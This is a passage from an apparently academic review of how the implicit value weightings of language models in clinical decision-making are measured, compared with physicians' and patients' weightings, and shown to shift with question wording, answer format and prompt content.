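The researchers asked 12 models for a recommendation on each case ten times in January 2026. The models had to answer as an experienced physician and choose one of the two options, without seeing the tags. A logistic regression then looked for the four weights that best explained each model's choices:

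$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first option})}{1-P(\text{first option})} = w_A\Delta_A + w_B\Delta_B + w_N\Delta_N + w_J\Delta_J$$

Each $\Delta$ is a difference from the table, and each $w$ is the weight of the corresponding principle. For the psychiatric case, the right-hand side is $-2w_A + w_B + 2w_N - w_J$. A model that weights autonomy heavily will tend towards discharge, and one that weights nonmaleficence heavily will tend towards the hold.

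The results appear as shares that add up to 100%. To obtain them, the researchers put the weights through the formula

$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{w_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{w_u/T}},$$

where $T$ controls how strongly a difference between weights shows up in the shares. They set it at 0.262, the value that best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. The table gives the share for each principle in per cent, with the models grouped by the principle that ranked highest.

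| Model | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 19.1 | 66.5 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9 | 58.5 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| GLM 4.6 | 11.1 | 51.9 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.9 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | 8.1 | 43.1 | 8.5 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2 | 35.5 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| Mistral Large | 22.1 | 32.7 | 21.1 | 24.1 |
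| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 44.5 |
| Ernie 4.5 VL | 17.3 | 27.0 | 16.0 | 39.7 |
| Sonar Pro | 12.8 | 16.1 | 32.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5 | 21.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 |

Autonomy ranked first in the pooled choices of 25 physicians but not for any model. A statistical test rejected equal weights for every model except Mistral Large and Ernie 4.5 VL.

The team repeated the exercise with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 25 July 2026. Beneficence still dominated at 68.7%, while autonomy roughly doubled to 12.0% and justice fell to 5.9%. The model's usual recommendation changed in six of the 50 cases. An audit of one version therefore gives a rough idea of the next version's priorities, but a hospital cannot assume that the advice on a particular dilemma will stay the same.

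### What the shares mean

The table's ratio of 11 between GPT-5.2's weights for beneficence and autonomy depends on $T$, so it does not measure how much more important beneficence is to the model. If the researchers had doubled $T$, the same choices would have given a ratio of 3.3. The order of the principles would not have changed, so for any one model the order is more informative than the distances between them.

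Converting the shares back into weights shows more clearly how strong these priorities are. With the weight of autonomy set at zero as a reference point, GPT-5.2 has weights of about 0.63 for beneficence, 0.18 for nonmaleficence and 0.22 for justice. For the psychiatric case, the sum is 0.63 + 2 × 0.18 − 0.22 = 0.77, which corresponds to a 68% chance of recommending the hold. The same calculation gives 32% for DeepSeek Chat. The two models tend toward opposite recommendations, as their profiles would suggest, but neither tendency is very strong.

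The typical model, however, gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in about 80% of the cases. If only the four weights and chance determined its answers, a case like this one would produce mixed answers much more often. Something the tags do not record, such as the patient's age or the wording of a prognosis, must therefore decide many individual cases. The profile describes a real tendency across the 50 dilemmas, but a patient could not use it to predict the advice in their own case with much confidence.

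The identification problem also arises here in a different form, because VALUEPRISM does not ask the models for probabilities. A model might recommend the hold because it gives great weight to preventing harm, or because it assigns a high probability to this patient attempting suicide. The case-writers tried to keep disputes about clinical effectiveness out of the dilemmas, but they could not remove all uncertainty. In the case of the premature baby, according to the description, nobody can yet know how severe her disability would be. Two models with the same values could choose differently if one predicted a severe disability and the other a mild one.

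The analyst's tags are a further assumption. Whether holding a psychiatric patient violates justice is debatable, and a different tag would lead to different weights. When physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, the highest-ranked principle changed for six of the 12 models.

Weights on principles are also harder to audit than cost ratios. A 20% share for autonomy doesn't imply a threshold that an inspector could test, because the tags record only whether a recommendation promotes or violates the principle. Overriding a patient's wishes about a blood test would count as −1, the same as overriding their wishes about an amputation. VALUEPRISM is better suited to comparing models with one another, or with doctors, on the same cases.

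### Ranking glucose profiles

Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026), in *What do LLMs value?*, applied the same general idea to a narrower question, a trade-off between two measurable quantities. A person with type 1 diabetes can wear a sensor that records glucose day and night. Too much insulin causes low glucose, which can lead to confusion or a seizure within minutes, and too little causes high glucose, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. Anyone who judges how well a patient is doing has to decide how much time spent low is as bad as a given amount of time spent high.

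The researchers created synthetic profiles of patients on three types of insulin treatment. They gave five commercial LLMs the summary statistics for two profiles at a time, asked which profile showed better control, and turned the answers into a percentile rank for each profile. They then compared each model's ranking with two standard measures.

One measure is time in range, the percentage of readings within a target band, usually 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre. It counts every reading outside the band equally, whether low or high. The other is the Glycemia Risk Index (GRI), in which higher scores are worse. Pylov, Sterner Isaksson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index in adults*, used the index to assess patients who switched from finger-prick tests to a sensor. Its formula is

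$$\text{GRI} = 3.0\,(\text{very low}) + 2.4\,(\text{low}) + 1.6\,(\text{very high}) + 0.8\,(\text{high}),$$

where each term in brackets is a percentage of time and the total has a maximum of 100. The formula is an explicit weighting. One percentage point of mildly low glucose counts as much as three points of mildly high glucose.

Those weights were themselves inferred from clinicians' rankings. According to *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, 330 experienced clinicians ranked two-week sensor records from 225 adults by the quality of their glucose control. The clinicians were not asked to put a number on how bad a low reading is. The developers then fitted a statistical model that predicted the rankings.

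Across all three types of treatment, the newer LLMs agreed more closely with the GRI than the older ones. Chandak, Healey and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards expert consensus. They also ran a perturbation analysis, which makes small changes to a profile to see how its ranking changes. Overall agreement with the GRI was good, but the analysis revealed differences in how much weight mildly low and mildly high readings received.

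Five invented profiles show how both findings can be true. The last column shows an alternative index that gives mildly low glucose the same weight as mildly high glucose, which is a third of the GRI's weight for mild lows. None of the profiles contains very low readings.

| Profile | Low | High | Very high | Time in range | GRI | Alternative index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 10% | 0% | 90% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
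| B | 4% | 20% | 0% | 76% | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| C | 1% | 27% | 0% | 72% | 24.0 | 22.4 |
| D | 2% | 30% | 10% | 58% | 44.8 | 41.6 |
| E | 1% | 35% | 25% | 39% | 70.4 | 68.8 |

The two indices rank the profiles in the same order except for B and C, and the correlation between the rankings is 0.9. The correlation is high because most of these patients differ so much that any sensible weighting ranks them the same way. An evaluator who reported only the correlation would call this excellent agreement and miss the indices' threefold disagreement about mild lows, which changes only the order of B and C. Patient B spends three more percentage points of time mildly low than patient C and seven fewer mildly high, so preferring B means counting a point of mild low as less than 7/3, or about 2.3, points of mild high.

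That comparison is also the one most likely to affect treatment. Doctors can recognise without software that patient E is in trouble. The decision to raise a patient's insulin dose is harder, because it often depends on whether slightly more time with low glucose is acceptable in return for less time with high glucose. A model that gives mild lows too little weight would recommend the higher dose too often. An auditor with a limited number of test cases would learn most from pairs like B and C, where plausible weightings give different answers.

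Disagreement with the GRI does not show that a model is wrong. The index summarises clinicians' opinions, and researchers have not yet established how well it predicts long-term complications. It also counts a mild low at three in the morning the same as one at lunchtime, although a sleeping patient may not notice the symptoms. A model that departed from the index for that reason could weight the risks better.

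In this exercise the models are given the full statistics for both patients, so they do not have to estimate how much time either one spends low. But the weight inferred from their choices still combines a factual estimate with a value judgment. A small weight on mild lows could reflect an estimate that they rarely cause harm, or a judgment that preventing blindness 20 years later matters more than the harm they do cause. The same ambiguity affects the 330 clinicians whose rankings produced the index, because nobody asked them how often they thought a mild low leads to something worse.

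## The case for letting patients' values set the weights

Measuring a system's weighting does not settle whose weighting it should use, and supporters of a fourth view say it should use the patient's. They argue that no default is neutral, so the developer should disclose the system's default and let the patient's values override it. *How To Put The Missing Human Values Back Into AI*, a panel abstract from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), makes this argument in terms of decision theory. Patients assume that the doctor is trying to maximise the patient's utilities, but an AI model may serve the preferences of providers or third parties. *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2022) likewise argues that doctors who use AI to help make decisions must take the patient's values into account.

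Simple cases require little from the patient. For the man with a 15% risk of high-grade prostate cancer, biopsy and monitoring are equally good if missing such a cancer is about 5.7 times (0.85/0.15) as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The system only needs to establish whether he would put the ratio above or below 5.7. It could tell him that if 20 men like him had a biopsy, three would learn of a cancer worth treating early and 17 would have an unnecessary procedure, and then ask whether he wants a biopsy.

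### Three letters about one boy

Yu and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the problem in 2024 with their growth-hormone case. The 14-year-old boy's height was at the 10th percentile, and his hormone level peaked at 8 nanograms per millilitre after stimulation. Doctors in the US usually consider a peak above 10 normal, while many other countries use a cutoff of 7. His bone age was 15, slightly ahead of his actual age.

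GPT-4 received the same facts in three separate sessions. Writing as the boy's endocrinologist, it urged the insurer to approve treatment as soon as possible. As the insurer's representative, it refused, because a level of 8 does not usually indicate a deficiency. As the parents, it told the boy that he was developing well and that the hormone could expose him to unnecessary risks. The endocrinologist's letter cited his bone age as a sign that time was running out, while the insurer's letter cited the same figure as evidence that he was growing normally.

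The prompts explain much of this, because Yu and colleagues asked the "endocrinologist" for a letter seeking approval and the "parents" for a letter discouraging their son. Only the insurer's prompt left the conclusion open. A competent lawyer could have written all three letters, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. But a family that read only one of these plausible letters would not know how easily the model could have written the others. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, one of the researchers, was still using the case in talks a year later. He estimated that a 3% fall in the rate at which insurers authorise care could redirect billions of dollars, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* (2025).

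It might seem fairer to combine everyone's values than to pick one party. Yu and colleagues warn that the utilities of competing parties are fundamentally incompatible, and cite the economist Kenneth Arrow. In 1950 Arrow showed that every method of combining people's rankings of three or more options breaks at least one of a short list of reasonable conditions. Majority voting, for instance, can go round in a circle. Suppose the parties rank three options for the boy as follows:

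| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | Two years of treatment | Six-month trial | No treatment |
| Doctor | Six-month trial | No treatment | Two years of treatment |
| Insurer | No treatment | Two years of treatment | Six-month trial |

The insurer puts the trial last because it costs money and is too short to add much height. Two of the three parties prefer full treatment to a trial, two prefer a trial to no treatment, and two prefer no treatment to full treatment. If they vote on two options at a time, the result depends on which pair comes first. A developer who "balances" the parties' interests has to break such ties, and doing so gives one party's values priority.

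### Labels for a system's default values

If somebody's values will always come first, patients have reason to ask whose. In September 2025, the Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare (RAISE) conference met in Portland, Maine, to develop a way to test AI systems' values. One participant, Rebecca Brendel of the HMS Center for Bioethics at Harvard Medical School, said that doctors, patients and health systems were "operating in the dark" about those values. A group led by Kohane then published *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* in NEJM AI in 2026, as the University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* announced. The paper proposes "Values In the Model" labels for AI systems, roughly like nutrition labels for food.

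The paper describes a 60-year-old man with low back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI scan to rule out rare but serious causes. An insurer's system recommends physiotherapy and waiting. Doctors could defend either recommendation, and the man could not tell that a business model had influenced the one he received.

The developer would supply part of the label by disclosing any viewpoint deliberately built into the system. Testing the system on cases where values conflict would supply the rest. In one such case, a young woman hospitalized with heart complications of anorexia is refusing oral supplements, and her doctors must decide whether to tube-feed her against her will. Clinicians split 47% to 53% between protecting her autonomy and preventing imminent harm, and 14 LLMs also gave conflicting answers. The RAISE group wants a large library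 of these cases, with answers from patients, clinicians, insurers and others. A label could then show that a system's answers usually match those of most insurers and conflict with those of most patients.

Basu (2026) explains in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* that the labels would separate allocative values, which concern the distribution of resources and business models, from individual-care values, such as risk tolerance and the importance of quality of life. This distinction helps define how far the patient's authority should extend. The man with back pain has a strong claim to decide how much the worry of a false alarm matters, but a much weaker claim to decide how much it matters that his scan delays someone else's. Neither he nor his doctor has any medical reason to care about the hospital's fee.

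An invented label for a system that advises on prostate biopsies might contain these entries:

| Entry | Supplied by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Intended viewpoint | Developer | Built for a hospital group that earns a fee per procedure |
| Allocative values | Developer and testers | Favours the group's own clinics when two options are close |
| Individual-care values | Testers | Recommends a biopsy from a 10% risk of high-grade cancer |
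| Comparison with people | Testers | Agrees with most urologists in 85% of cases and with most patients in 70% |

The third entry is more specific than the RAISE group's suggestions, such as stating whether a system leans towards aggressive or conservative treatment. Nutrition labels work partly because a gram is a standard unit, whereas "aggressive" has no agreed unit. A man who reads that the system recommends a biopsy at 10% risk or above can compare that threshold with his own view.

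Basu makes a first attempt to collect data for such labels. Four models, given no patient preference, each made a recommendation and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4 in a cardiology case and 3 in an oncology case. DeepSeek-R1 rated its advice 3 in both, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs 2 in both. Basu concludes that labels would need separate entries for each specialty. This is plausible, but the evidence is one case per specialty. Because each model rated its own advice, GPT-5.2 might have recommended much the same care as Claude but described it as more aggressive. A published label would need independent raters and many more cases.

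It would also need a maintainer. According to Basu, the RAISE group concluded that no existing organisation combines the necessary expertise in AI, clinical medicine and ethics. Independence may be harder to secure than expertise. The supporters of the 2025 conference included Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Abridge, which sells AI software to hospitals, and a body that relied on such companies for money would be evaluating its own funders. The maintainer would also have to keep writing new cases, since popular tests tend to end up in developers' training data.

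### How the models compare with doctors

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) made the kind of comparison a label would need. They asked 25 US physicians to choose a recommendation in each of the 50 VALUEPRISM dilemmas they had used to infer the models' weights on four ethical principles.

The physicians disagreed widely. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.244, on a scale where 0 means people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the votes. The researchers also inferred how much weight each physician and the whole panel gave to four ethical principles. The panel's weights were 44% for autonomy, 29% for beneficence, 15% for nonmaleficence and 13% for justice.

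To judge whether a model's priorities would be unusual in a doctor, the researchers measured the distance between two sets of weights, $P$ and $Q$, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v P_v\log_2\frac{P_v}{M_v} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v Q_v\log_2\frac{Q_v}{M_v}, \qquad M_v = \frac{P_v+Q_v}{2}$$

The distance ranges from 0 for identical weights to 1 for weights with no overlap. The researchers calculated each physician's distance from the pooled weights of the others, and repeated this on 10,000 resampled versions of the panel. They counted a model as an outlier if its distance from the pooled weights was greater than 95% of the physicians' distances, a threshold of 0.147.

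Eight of the 12 models fell within the limit, and Gemini 3 Pro was the closest at 0.016. The outliers were GPT-5.2 (0.176), Grok 4 (0.167), Sonar Pro (0.150) and Kimi K2 (0.149). All four gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the weight. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol came just inside the limit at 0.141.

Six of the eight models within the limit gave autonomy less weight than 24 of the 25 physicians on the panel did. The physicians' individual weights for autonomy ranged from 17% to 81%. The six models are still within the limit because the measure includes only the size of the difference from the pooled weights, not its direction. GLM 4.6, which gave autonomy 11%, is about as far from the pooled weights as the physician who gave it 81%.

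The physicians' range is also partly noise. Each physician answered each case only once, and for 14 of the 25 the researchers could not rule out equal weights on all four principles. A second statistical model, which pulls such uncertain estimates towards the group average, narrowed the range. In that analysis eight LLMs, rather than four, each had at least an 88% probability of lying outside it. The number of outliers therefore depends on the method, but under both methods the typical LLM gives autonomy much less weight than these physicians do.

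Other doctors might give it less weight too. The researchers recruited the panel by direct outreach, mainly at academic medical centres, for an unpaid survey of ethical dilemmas that took about an hour. Doctors who volunteer for this may have unusual priorities. More importantly for supporters of patients' values, no patients took part, so the study cannot show whether the models or the doctors are closer to what patients want.

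Chandak, Alkin and colleagues are particularly concerned about a single model advising very many people. Suppose 55% of doctors would recommend one option in a dilemma and 45% the other. If 1,000 patients each see a doctor chosen at random, about 450 will hear the minority view, and any patient can seek a second opinion. A model that always answers the same way gives all 1,000 the same advice. The researchers consider showing doctors answers from several models with different priorities, but note that choosing the models is itself a value judgement.

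Variety among doctors doesn't serve patients especially well either, because it leaves the match between patient and doctor to luck. A patient whose values favour the minority option has a 45% chance of seeing a doctor who agrees. Asking patients what they value could work better than relying on a random doctor or a jury of models.

### Three rival standards

The best argument for using physicians' consensus is their experience. A man deciding about prostate surgery has probably never lived with incontinence, while his urologist may have followed hundreds of men who have. Doctors also have professional duties and can lose their licences. But the 25 physicians reached no consensus in about half of the VALUEPRISM cases, and those are the cases where a standard would be most useful. Kohane ran into a similar difficulty when he compared three LLMs with a "one-person expert panel", himself, on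 which of two simulated patients should have priority. Harvard Magazine reports that the models agreed with him on straightforward pairs but much less often when both patients had acute needs. If doctors disagree with one another about such pairs, a mismatch with one doctor is weak evidence that a model is wrong.

An expert index, such as the Glycemia Risk Index that Chandak, Healey and colleagues used to assess LLMs' judgements of glucose control, produces a single answer that anyone can recalculate. A hospital can use it to compare this year's model with last year's. Patients also don't have to decide how many minutes of mildly high glucose are as bad as one minute of mildly low glucose, which few could do. The index sets that number at three, but this may be too low for a bus driver or someone who lives alone, because either could come to serious harm during an episode of low glucose.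 A system could use the index as its default and let patients like these raise the weight on low glucose.

The third option is to use a population's average weights. Health economists estimate them by surveying a random sample of the public, for example with the EQ-5D questionnaire, which describes a person's health on five dimensions such as pain and mobility. In a time trade-off, a respondent who considers eight years in good health as good as ten years with a condition gives the condition a utility of 0.8. In a standard gamble, the respondent chooses between living with the condition and a gamble that brings either normal health or death. If the two seem equally good when the chance of normal health is 80%, the utility is also 0.8.

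Averages of this kind can mislead when a doctor applies them to an individual. Suppose half of the people with a condition give it a utility of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, for an average of 0.80. An operation cures 90% of patients and kills 10%, so its expected utility is 0.90. A doctor using the average would operate on everyone, but half of the patients would rather live with the condition.

Population weights make more sense for decisions about allocating shared resources, such as which treatments a public health service should fund. Everyone contributes to the budget, and a common scale prevents patients from getting more simply by claiming to value their own recovery more highly. A service could reasonably use population weights to decide which treatments to offer and each patient's weights to choose among them.

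Smaller populations might have their own weights. When an audience member asked Kohane whether ethical codes would have to vary by ZIP code, he replied that developers can and should tune models to local differences. His Human Values Project is testing LLMs against the decisions of communities in rural India and in Chinese and American cities. Local weights would still be averages, so they may not match an individual patient's values.

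### How patients' weights differ from clinicians'

Patients and doctors can weight the same outcomes differently, so it matters whose values an AI system uses. In 2001 P. J. Devereaux and colleagues studied 61 people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that can cause strokes, and 63 physicians who treated it. They asked both groups how much extra bleeding they would accept from warfarin, a drug that prevents these strokes. On average the patients would accept about 17 extra bleeds per 100 people over two years, and the physicians about 10. Both groups were considering the same reduction in strokes, so the patients gave a bleed about 40% less weight, relative to a stroke, than the physicians did. An AI system built on the physicians' weights would have advised some of these patients against warfarin at bleeding risks they would accept.

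Doctors' weights also seem to matter more than patients' in practice. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues cite research by David Cutler and others that examined why health spending varies between US regions and found that physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment were the strongest single predictor, ahead of patients' preferences and financial incentives.

Some patients notice when a threshold looks arbitrary. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* describes a tool that recommended a mental health referral when the risk of postpartum depression exceeded 30%. Patients struggled to understand why such cut-offs existed, and one, who assumed that treatment started at 75% or 80%, asked, "what about those people in the middle?" A 30% threshold implies that missing a case is about 2.3 times as bad as making a needless referral. If patients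 were told this ratio, they could dispute it directly.

A system could not simply record a patient's values once and reuse them. According to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, the values patients consider most relevant depend on the decision. When they plan for care at the end of life, for example, they mention independence, dignity and the capacity to make decisions. A man's answer about prostate biopsies would reveal little about how he would weigh a stroke against a bleed.

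Some patients cannot say what they value. The premature baby in the VALUEPRISM case has never held a preference, and an unconscious adult can no longer express one. Basu mentions a proposal by Brian Earp and colleagues for a "personalized patient preference predictor", which would estimate what a particular person would have chosen. That might help with the unconscious adult, but the weights for the baby have to come from someone else's values.

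### Preferences that form during the consultation

Many patients who can answer have never thought about the trade-off before, so they form a view during the consultation, when the advice can influence it. Basu quotes a warning from the ethicists Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that LLMs could interfere with this process by "subtly steering patients toward certain value hierarchies". A system might then faithfully follow values that it helped the patient form.

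Small changes in wording can greatly affect which treatment people choose. Yu and colleagues cite a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and others, in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival but carried a risk of immediate death. Some participants read that 90 of every 100 patients survive the operation, and others read that 10 die. In the first group, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second, and physicians were as susceptible as patients. An LLM generates new wording in every conversation. If it usually described surgery in terms of survival, more patients would ask for surgery, and an auditor who checked only whether the advice matched their requests would find nothing wrong.

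Supporters can reply that doctors shape preferences too, so adopting the doctors' weights would not avoid the problem. Patients also need help to form a view about outcomes they have never experienced, and they may get more help from an hour of questioning an LLM than from ten minutes with a surgeon.

The system could at least check how settled a preference is by asking about the trade-off in two ways. Suppose a man's answers imply that a missed cancer is as bad as four unnecessary biopsies when the question emphasises survival, and as bad as nine when it emphasises death. His threshold for a biopsy is then a cancer risk between 10% and 20%. If his risk is 25%, both answers favour a biopsy, and if it is 8%, both favour monitoring. At 15% they conflict, and the system should tell him so instead of picking the answer that suits its default.

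Researchers could test whether models steer patients' values by randomly assigning patients who face the same decision to discuss it with either a model that leans towards intervention or one that leans towards waiting. Someone independent would then ask each patient about the trade-off. If the two groups ended up with different weights, the models' defaults would have influenced the values that were supposed to replace them.

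## Whether a model has a stable weighting to find

All four views assume that an AI system's weighting stays the same from one conversation to the next. Suppose a chatbot recommends a biopsy once the risk of high-grade cancer reaches 10% when a doctor asks for the best next step, but only once it reaches 25% when a patient asks whether he really needs one. A value label that gave the threshold as 10% would be wrong for the patient, and so would a cost ratio inferred from the doctor's questions. If the developer had fixed the ratio at nine, the chatbot would follow it only with the doctor. A trial in which doctors used the chatbot would not show how patients fared when they asked their own questions, and a patient who wanted to replace the default with his own values could not find out what the default was.

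A model could give the same answer whenever someone repeats or rewords a question and still not have a single weighting. For example, it could consistently recommend a biopsy to one man with an 8% risk and monitoring to a similar man with a 15% risk, but no threshold would fit both answers. A weighting describes the model only if one set of weights accounts for its choices across many cases and ways of asking.

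### Repeating the question

In the VALUEPRISM study, Chandak and colleagues measured how much a model's ten answers to the same dilemma varied by their entropy:

$$H = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

Here $q$ is the share of answers that favoured one of the two options. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.47 if nine do, and 1 if they split evenly. The median entropy was zero for 11 of the 12 models, so each of those 11 chose the same option all ten times in at least half of the 50 cases.

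The prompt's instruction to choose an option does not explain the result. When the researchers retested ten of the models without it, about 99% of the responses still recommended one of the options, and the typical share of cases with near-unanimous answers fell only from 80% to 77%.

The models were as consistent on dilemmas that divided physicians as on other dilemmas. The average correlation between a model's variability on a case and physicians' disagreement about it was −0.005. A patient who gets the same advice twice therefore learns nothing about whether doctors would agree with it. Consistent advice is also weak evidence of a weighting, because a program that chose its advice by counting the letters in the prompt would also give the same advice each time it got the same prompt.

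### Rewording the question

To test the effect of wording, Chandak and colleagues picked out the phrases in each case that expressed values, such as a patient's preference for one treatment. They rewrote these phrases at five levels, changing from a fifth of the words to all of them, and gave the new versions to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At every level, under 9% of the answers differed from the model's usual choice, compared with 3% when the researchers reran the original text. Reversing the meaning of the phrases, so that the patient now preferred the other treatment, raised the figure to 23%. The models evidently respond more to what a phrase means than to its wording, although about three quarters of their answers stayed the same even when the meaning was reversed.

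Other changes of wording have had much larger effects. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, compared equivalent phrases such as "80% chance of success" and "20% chance of not succeeding". They wrote 240 scenarios, a quarter of them about healthcare and the rest about finance, careers and legal matters, with chances of success from 20% to 80%. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed in 32.4% of the pairs, from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Random variation accounts for little of this. In a follow-up with three models, answers differed 7.1% of the time when the same wording was repeated and 34.3% of the time between the two wordings.

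Only 0.6% of the pairs went from yes to no or the reverse. Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain", an answer that VALUEPRISM does not offer, which may partly explain why it found so little effect. When the wording mentioned failure, the models most often moved from uncertain to no, and next most often from yes to uncertain. Both shifts make a model less willing to act, and they would change the weights that an auditor infers. In this invented example, giving a treatment that fails counts as 1, and the other weights follow from the points at which the advice changes:

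| Wording | Advises against | Uncertain | Advises in favour | Weight of withholding a treatment that would have worked | Weight of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | Below 20% | 20% to 70% | Above 70% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Chance of failure | Below 40% | 40% to 80% | Above 80% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

An auditor would conclude that the model gives more weight to missing a benefit than to giving a treatment that doesn't help if they described the treatment by its successes, but would conclude the opposite if they described it by its failures.

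Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the disagreement between wordings to 6.7%, about the same as when the same prompt was repeated. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves reduced it only to 22.8%. A developer can therefore remove most of this instability by rewriting the input to state both probabilities. Zhang and colleagues point out that the resulting advice could still be consistently bad.

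### Changing the answers on offer

The answer format can also shift a model's clinical cut-off. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, failed to send about half of emergency cases to an emergency department. Their prompt required a letter from A (stay at home) to D (emergency department now) and ruled out clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much that format mattered.

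They first wrote their own case of worsening asthma and varied only the answer format. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. With the same change, GPT-5.2 rose from 4 runs to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25, while two Claude models chose the emergency department every time in both formats. An auditor who used only the letter format would have concluded that the first three models put little weight on missing an emergency.

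The effect was reversed on the original study's cases. Four of those were unambiguous emergencies, and six models under-triaged them 17% of the time with the original prompt. The rate was 50% when the prompt gave the same facts in a patient's own style and the models answered in free text. It fell to 21% when the models answered the patient-style message with a letter instead of free text.

Part of that difference comes from scoring. Every free-text answer that counted as a failure had advised the patient to be seen the same day. Graders placed these answers under "within 24 to 48 hours" because the only more urgent option on the scale was the emergency department. Many free-text answers were also conditional, telling the patient to go to hospital if some further sign was present. Converting such an answer to a letter removes the threshold it contains. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge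 that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders score it.

Adding options can have a similar effect. *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026) gave models the same descriptions of patients who might need opioids but added "Medium (2 weeks)" and "None of the above" to the dosage options. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 32.5 percentage points, although the original correct answers were still available. An auditor who had inferred the model's weighting from the shorter list might therefore mispredict its choices from the longer one, even if a doctor might also be drawn to a middle option.

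### Fitting one set of weights

The weights inferred from a model's choices can change when the cases are retagged, even though the choices stay the same. When physicians retagged the VALUEPRISM cases, pairs of physicians gave the same tag 59% of the time on average, and most disagreements were about whether a principle was at stake at all. When Chandak and colleagues refitted the weights with the new tags, the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only two of the 12 models.

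This shows that the method cannot reliably rank a model's principles when experts disagree about what each choice means. It does not show that the models are unstable, because the researchers reused the same model decisions. Comparisons with physicians changed less. The order of the models by distance from the physicians' weights had a rank correlation of 0.788 with the original order, equivalent to 59 of the 66 pairs of models keeping the same relative order.

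Cost ratios avoid the tagging problem. Yamin and colleagues studied four diagnostic tasks and checked how often a model's decision matched the one implied by its fitted weights and stated probability. They repeated the check after adding either the true probability or the model's earlier estimate to the prompt, fitting new weights each time.

| Model | No probability in prompt | True probability added | Model's own estimate added |
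|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 89.8% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 98.8% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 90.6% | 85.0% |

The scores in the first column are well above the one-third expected from choosing randomly among three options, but they can overstate or understate how stable a model's weighting is. A model that defers on nearly every patient will score highly under any weighting that penalizes deferral only lightly. GPT-5 at minimal reasoning scored 98.6% on the diabetes task, which may reflect little more than giving nearly the same answer each time. A model with perfectly stable weights would score below 100% if its choices were somewhat random, since some patients fall close to a threshold.

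The last column gives the most reason to doubt that the models have a fixed weighting. The added number came from the same model in a separate session, so it contained no outside information about the patient. Yet it substantially changed the implied cost ratios and made the models more decisive, as if deferral had become more costly.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether weights fitted to decisions made without a probability in the prompt would carry over to prompts that included one. They used those weights to predict how much giving each model the true probabilities would reduce the loss from its errors. The predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual reductions, so larger predicted reductions tended to go with smaller actual ones. When the weights were refitted to the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75. The weights fitted to each prompt described the model's decisions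 under that prompt reasonably well, but not its decisions under the other.

The fit was closer in emergency triage, where the models had only two options. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested six models, each at three reasoning levels, on 1,248 versions of the cases from the ChatGPT Health study. One cost ratio, together with the model's stated probability, generally reproduced between 80% and 100% of the decisions under a given prompt. The default ratio differed between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. A value label would therefore have to name both the model and the reasoning level, and a company that lowered the reasoning level to save money could unintentionally change the weighting.

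ChatGPT Health itself fitted a single weighting less well. It caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it, ranked patients well enough that a single threshold on its probabilities would have caught more emergencies for the same number of false alarms. The researchers suggest that the service may not have followed one consistent weighting. The cause is uncertain because they could not query the version used in the original study, and its instructions and safeguards are not public.

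### Whether stated probabilities behave like beliefs

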